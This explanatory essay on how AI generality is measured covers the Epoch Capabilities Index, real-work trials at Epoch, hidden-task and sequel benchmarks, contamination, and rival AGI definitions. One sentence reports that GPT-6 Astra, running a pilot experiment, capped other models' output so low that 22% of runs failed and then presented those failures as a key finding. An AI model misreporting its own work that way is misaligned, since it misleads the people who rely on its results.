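Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Scores have risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend. This is good evidence of rapid progress on the kinds of tasks in the index.

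#### What one number hides

Epoch AI also calculates scores for single domains, such as mathematics. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in that domain alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives results for two models from an earlier calculation of the index.

| | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
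|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

The general score would mislead someone choosing a model to write software. A later version of the index estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another, and gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. This is the probability that Astra ranks higher on the general scale, not that it will be better at a user's particular task.

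Comparisons with people are even harder. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human baselines to a similar scale but calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable". One number can't show that a machine is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without help. Graders judged the work by the standards that apply to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

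GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The leading models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

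The November round is more informative about the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings.

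A gap of 17 points is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied by about 30 points from task to task, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, and chance could occasionally produce a lead this big. All the tasks also come from one research organisation. The result is decent evidence that a tie on the index doesn't guarantee similar performance at open-ended work, but only weak evidence that Fable 5.2 does better work in general.

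Another test published in the same month ranked the two models in the opposite order, which supports this caution. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being poor at software engineering. So which of the two models looks more capable depends on the tasks.

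#### ARC scores and users' preferences

Dhar and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025. They plotted models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 beside their ratings on LMArena, a site where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The rankings differed, and the researchers concluded that intelligence tests are poor predictors of general usefulness.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The argument relies on how a chart of the comparison looks, and the chart includes too few models to distinguish a weak relationship from a strong one. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.3, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, which includes the 0.73 correlation that Epoch AI found between typical benchmarks. Preference ratings also partly reflect tone and presentation, so a mismatch doesn't show which test is the worse guide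 to a model's abilities. The comparison does support the narrower point that a company should not choose a chat assistant by its ARC score.

### Tests made of unseen tasks

Hidden tasks are the most direct way to check whether success carries over to new problems. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, let entrants practise on a public set of simple arcade-style games and then ran their programs on unseen games. Because programs in the original version could simulate the result of a move before making it, success showed general skill at planning more than ability to learn unfamiliar rules.

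In procedural generation, a program creates an almost unlimited supply of new levels or worlds. OpenAI's Procgen Benchmark (2019) uses this method in 16 games. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones. Agents that had trained on few levels did much worse on the new ones, which showed that they had partly memorised their training levels. But a new level of a familiar game tests what Chollet calls local generalisation. The competition's hidden games, like those of ARC-AGI-3, require broader generalisation.

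Sequels to commercial games can provide another check on how much prior knowledge affects a model's score. In SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark, models play the card-based strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old and much discussed online. For this check, the researchers also used the sequel, which came out in 2026.

| Share of games won at the hardest setting | Original | Sequel |
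|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | 95% |

Astra's win rate rose from 17% in the original game to 35% in the sequel, but this doesn't mean that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. However, Astra also came closer to top players, winning about a fifth as often as they did in the original and over a third as often in the sequel. If its skill had come mainly from knowledge of the original, it would probably have fallen further behind people in the sequel. The test still covers only a slightly unfamiliar game, because the sequel is closely related to the original.

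EBR-bench, another Epoch AI test, measures improvement with practice by having models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, Neon and Carbon, are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. This is encouraging evidence that these models can learn within one game, but not that they can apply that learning to different tasks.

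All these tests have the same statistical limit. Success on a random sample of tasks predicts success only on the rest of the collection the sample came from. Success on hidden arcade games can support a prediction about other arcade games by the same designers, but not about drafting contracts, which were never in the collection.

### How apparent breadth gets inflated

**Contamination** happens when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, its score is

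c + (1 − c)s

where s is its true success rate on new questions. With a true rate of 50% and a fifth of the questions leaked, the model scores 60%. Benchmarks in many subjects circulate on the same internet, so contamination can raise scores in all of them together and look like broad ability.

Contamination affects current models too. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the security company Endor Labs gave Fable 5.2 coding tasks based on software problems that developers had already fixed. It discarded 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the real fix from training. Testers who don't look for recalled answers would count them as skill. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that AI-written code is unsafe, but it gains little from discarding recalled solutions.

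Training aimed at a test can inflate a score even if no test questions have leaked, as ARC Prize believes happened with its first two tests. Hong and colleagues compare such training to teaching a student to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. If developers do this for most of the benchmarks in an index, the index rises, though performance on other work may barely change. The correlations between benchmarks also rise, because the companies that prepare most thoroughly do well on all of them.

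The choice of tasks affects generality scores, even honest ones. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers often pick tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones. Neither criterion favours a representative sample of what people do. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure the work where advanced AI will matter most. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* drops eight benchmarks that people find easy. Both choices suit their purposes, but leaving out tasks that people find easy could hide the gaps that testers should look for under Legg's criterion.

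In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer warned that narrowing the tasks produces more eye-catching results and attracts funding, but human-level skill in a narrow area such as chess doesn't necessarily generalise. Rohrer preferred to keep a test broad from the start and gradually raise the required performance.

### Has AGI arrived?

Brockman is the most prominent person to suggest that general AI has arrived. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, summarised his message at the launch of GPT-6 Astra as "AGI is here". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. These results rule out the idea that such models only repeat familiar answers. But both tests have clear rules for success, so they do not test open-ended judgement, which Epoch AI found to be the models' weakest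 area. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied a lower standard in 2023, when they argued that the language models of the time were already AGIs.

The business professor Ethan Mollick nearly agrees with Brockman. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He calls it jagged because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs.

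Marcus, by contrast, has argued that AGI is not even imminent. Epoch's researchers did not set out to settle the question with their test, but they concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch".

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Sets no threshold for AGI | No verdict possible |
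| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Met in ARC-AGI-3's games by GPT-6.2 Astra with the provider adapter; not shown elsewhere |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical human results on a broad suite, then a failed search for gaps | Lacks data |
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks | Lacks data; Epoch's results count against it |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% across ten domains | Lacks data; GPT-5 had 57% |
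| Google DeepMind's cognitive profile | No pass mark, but no faculty may lag behind people | Lacks data |
| Evenness of success | Sets no threshold for AGI | No verdict possible |
| Mollick's definition | Expert level at most intellectual computer tasks | Nearly met, in Mollick's judgement |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met, on the evidence so far |

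The last verdict relies partly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index was released. Fable 5 is older than the models in the table, and the success rate is rising fast, so the figure understates what the newest models can do. They would still have to improve enormously to complete most freelance projects, and the charter's definition also covers physical work.

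Epoch's results count against a claim of Competent AGI but not against a claim of minimal AGI, because the first compares a model with skilled adults and the second with a typical person. Epoch's employees are specialists, and most adults could not design their experiments or charts either, so a model that fails at this work may still match a typical person.
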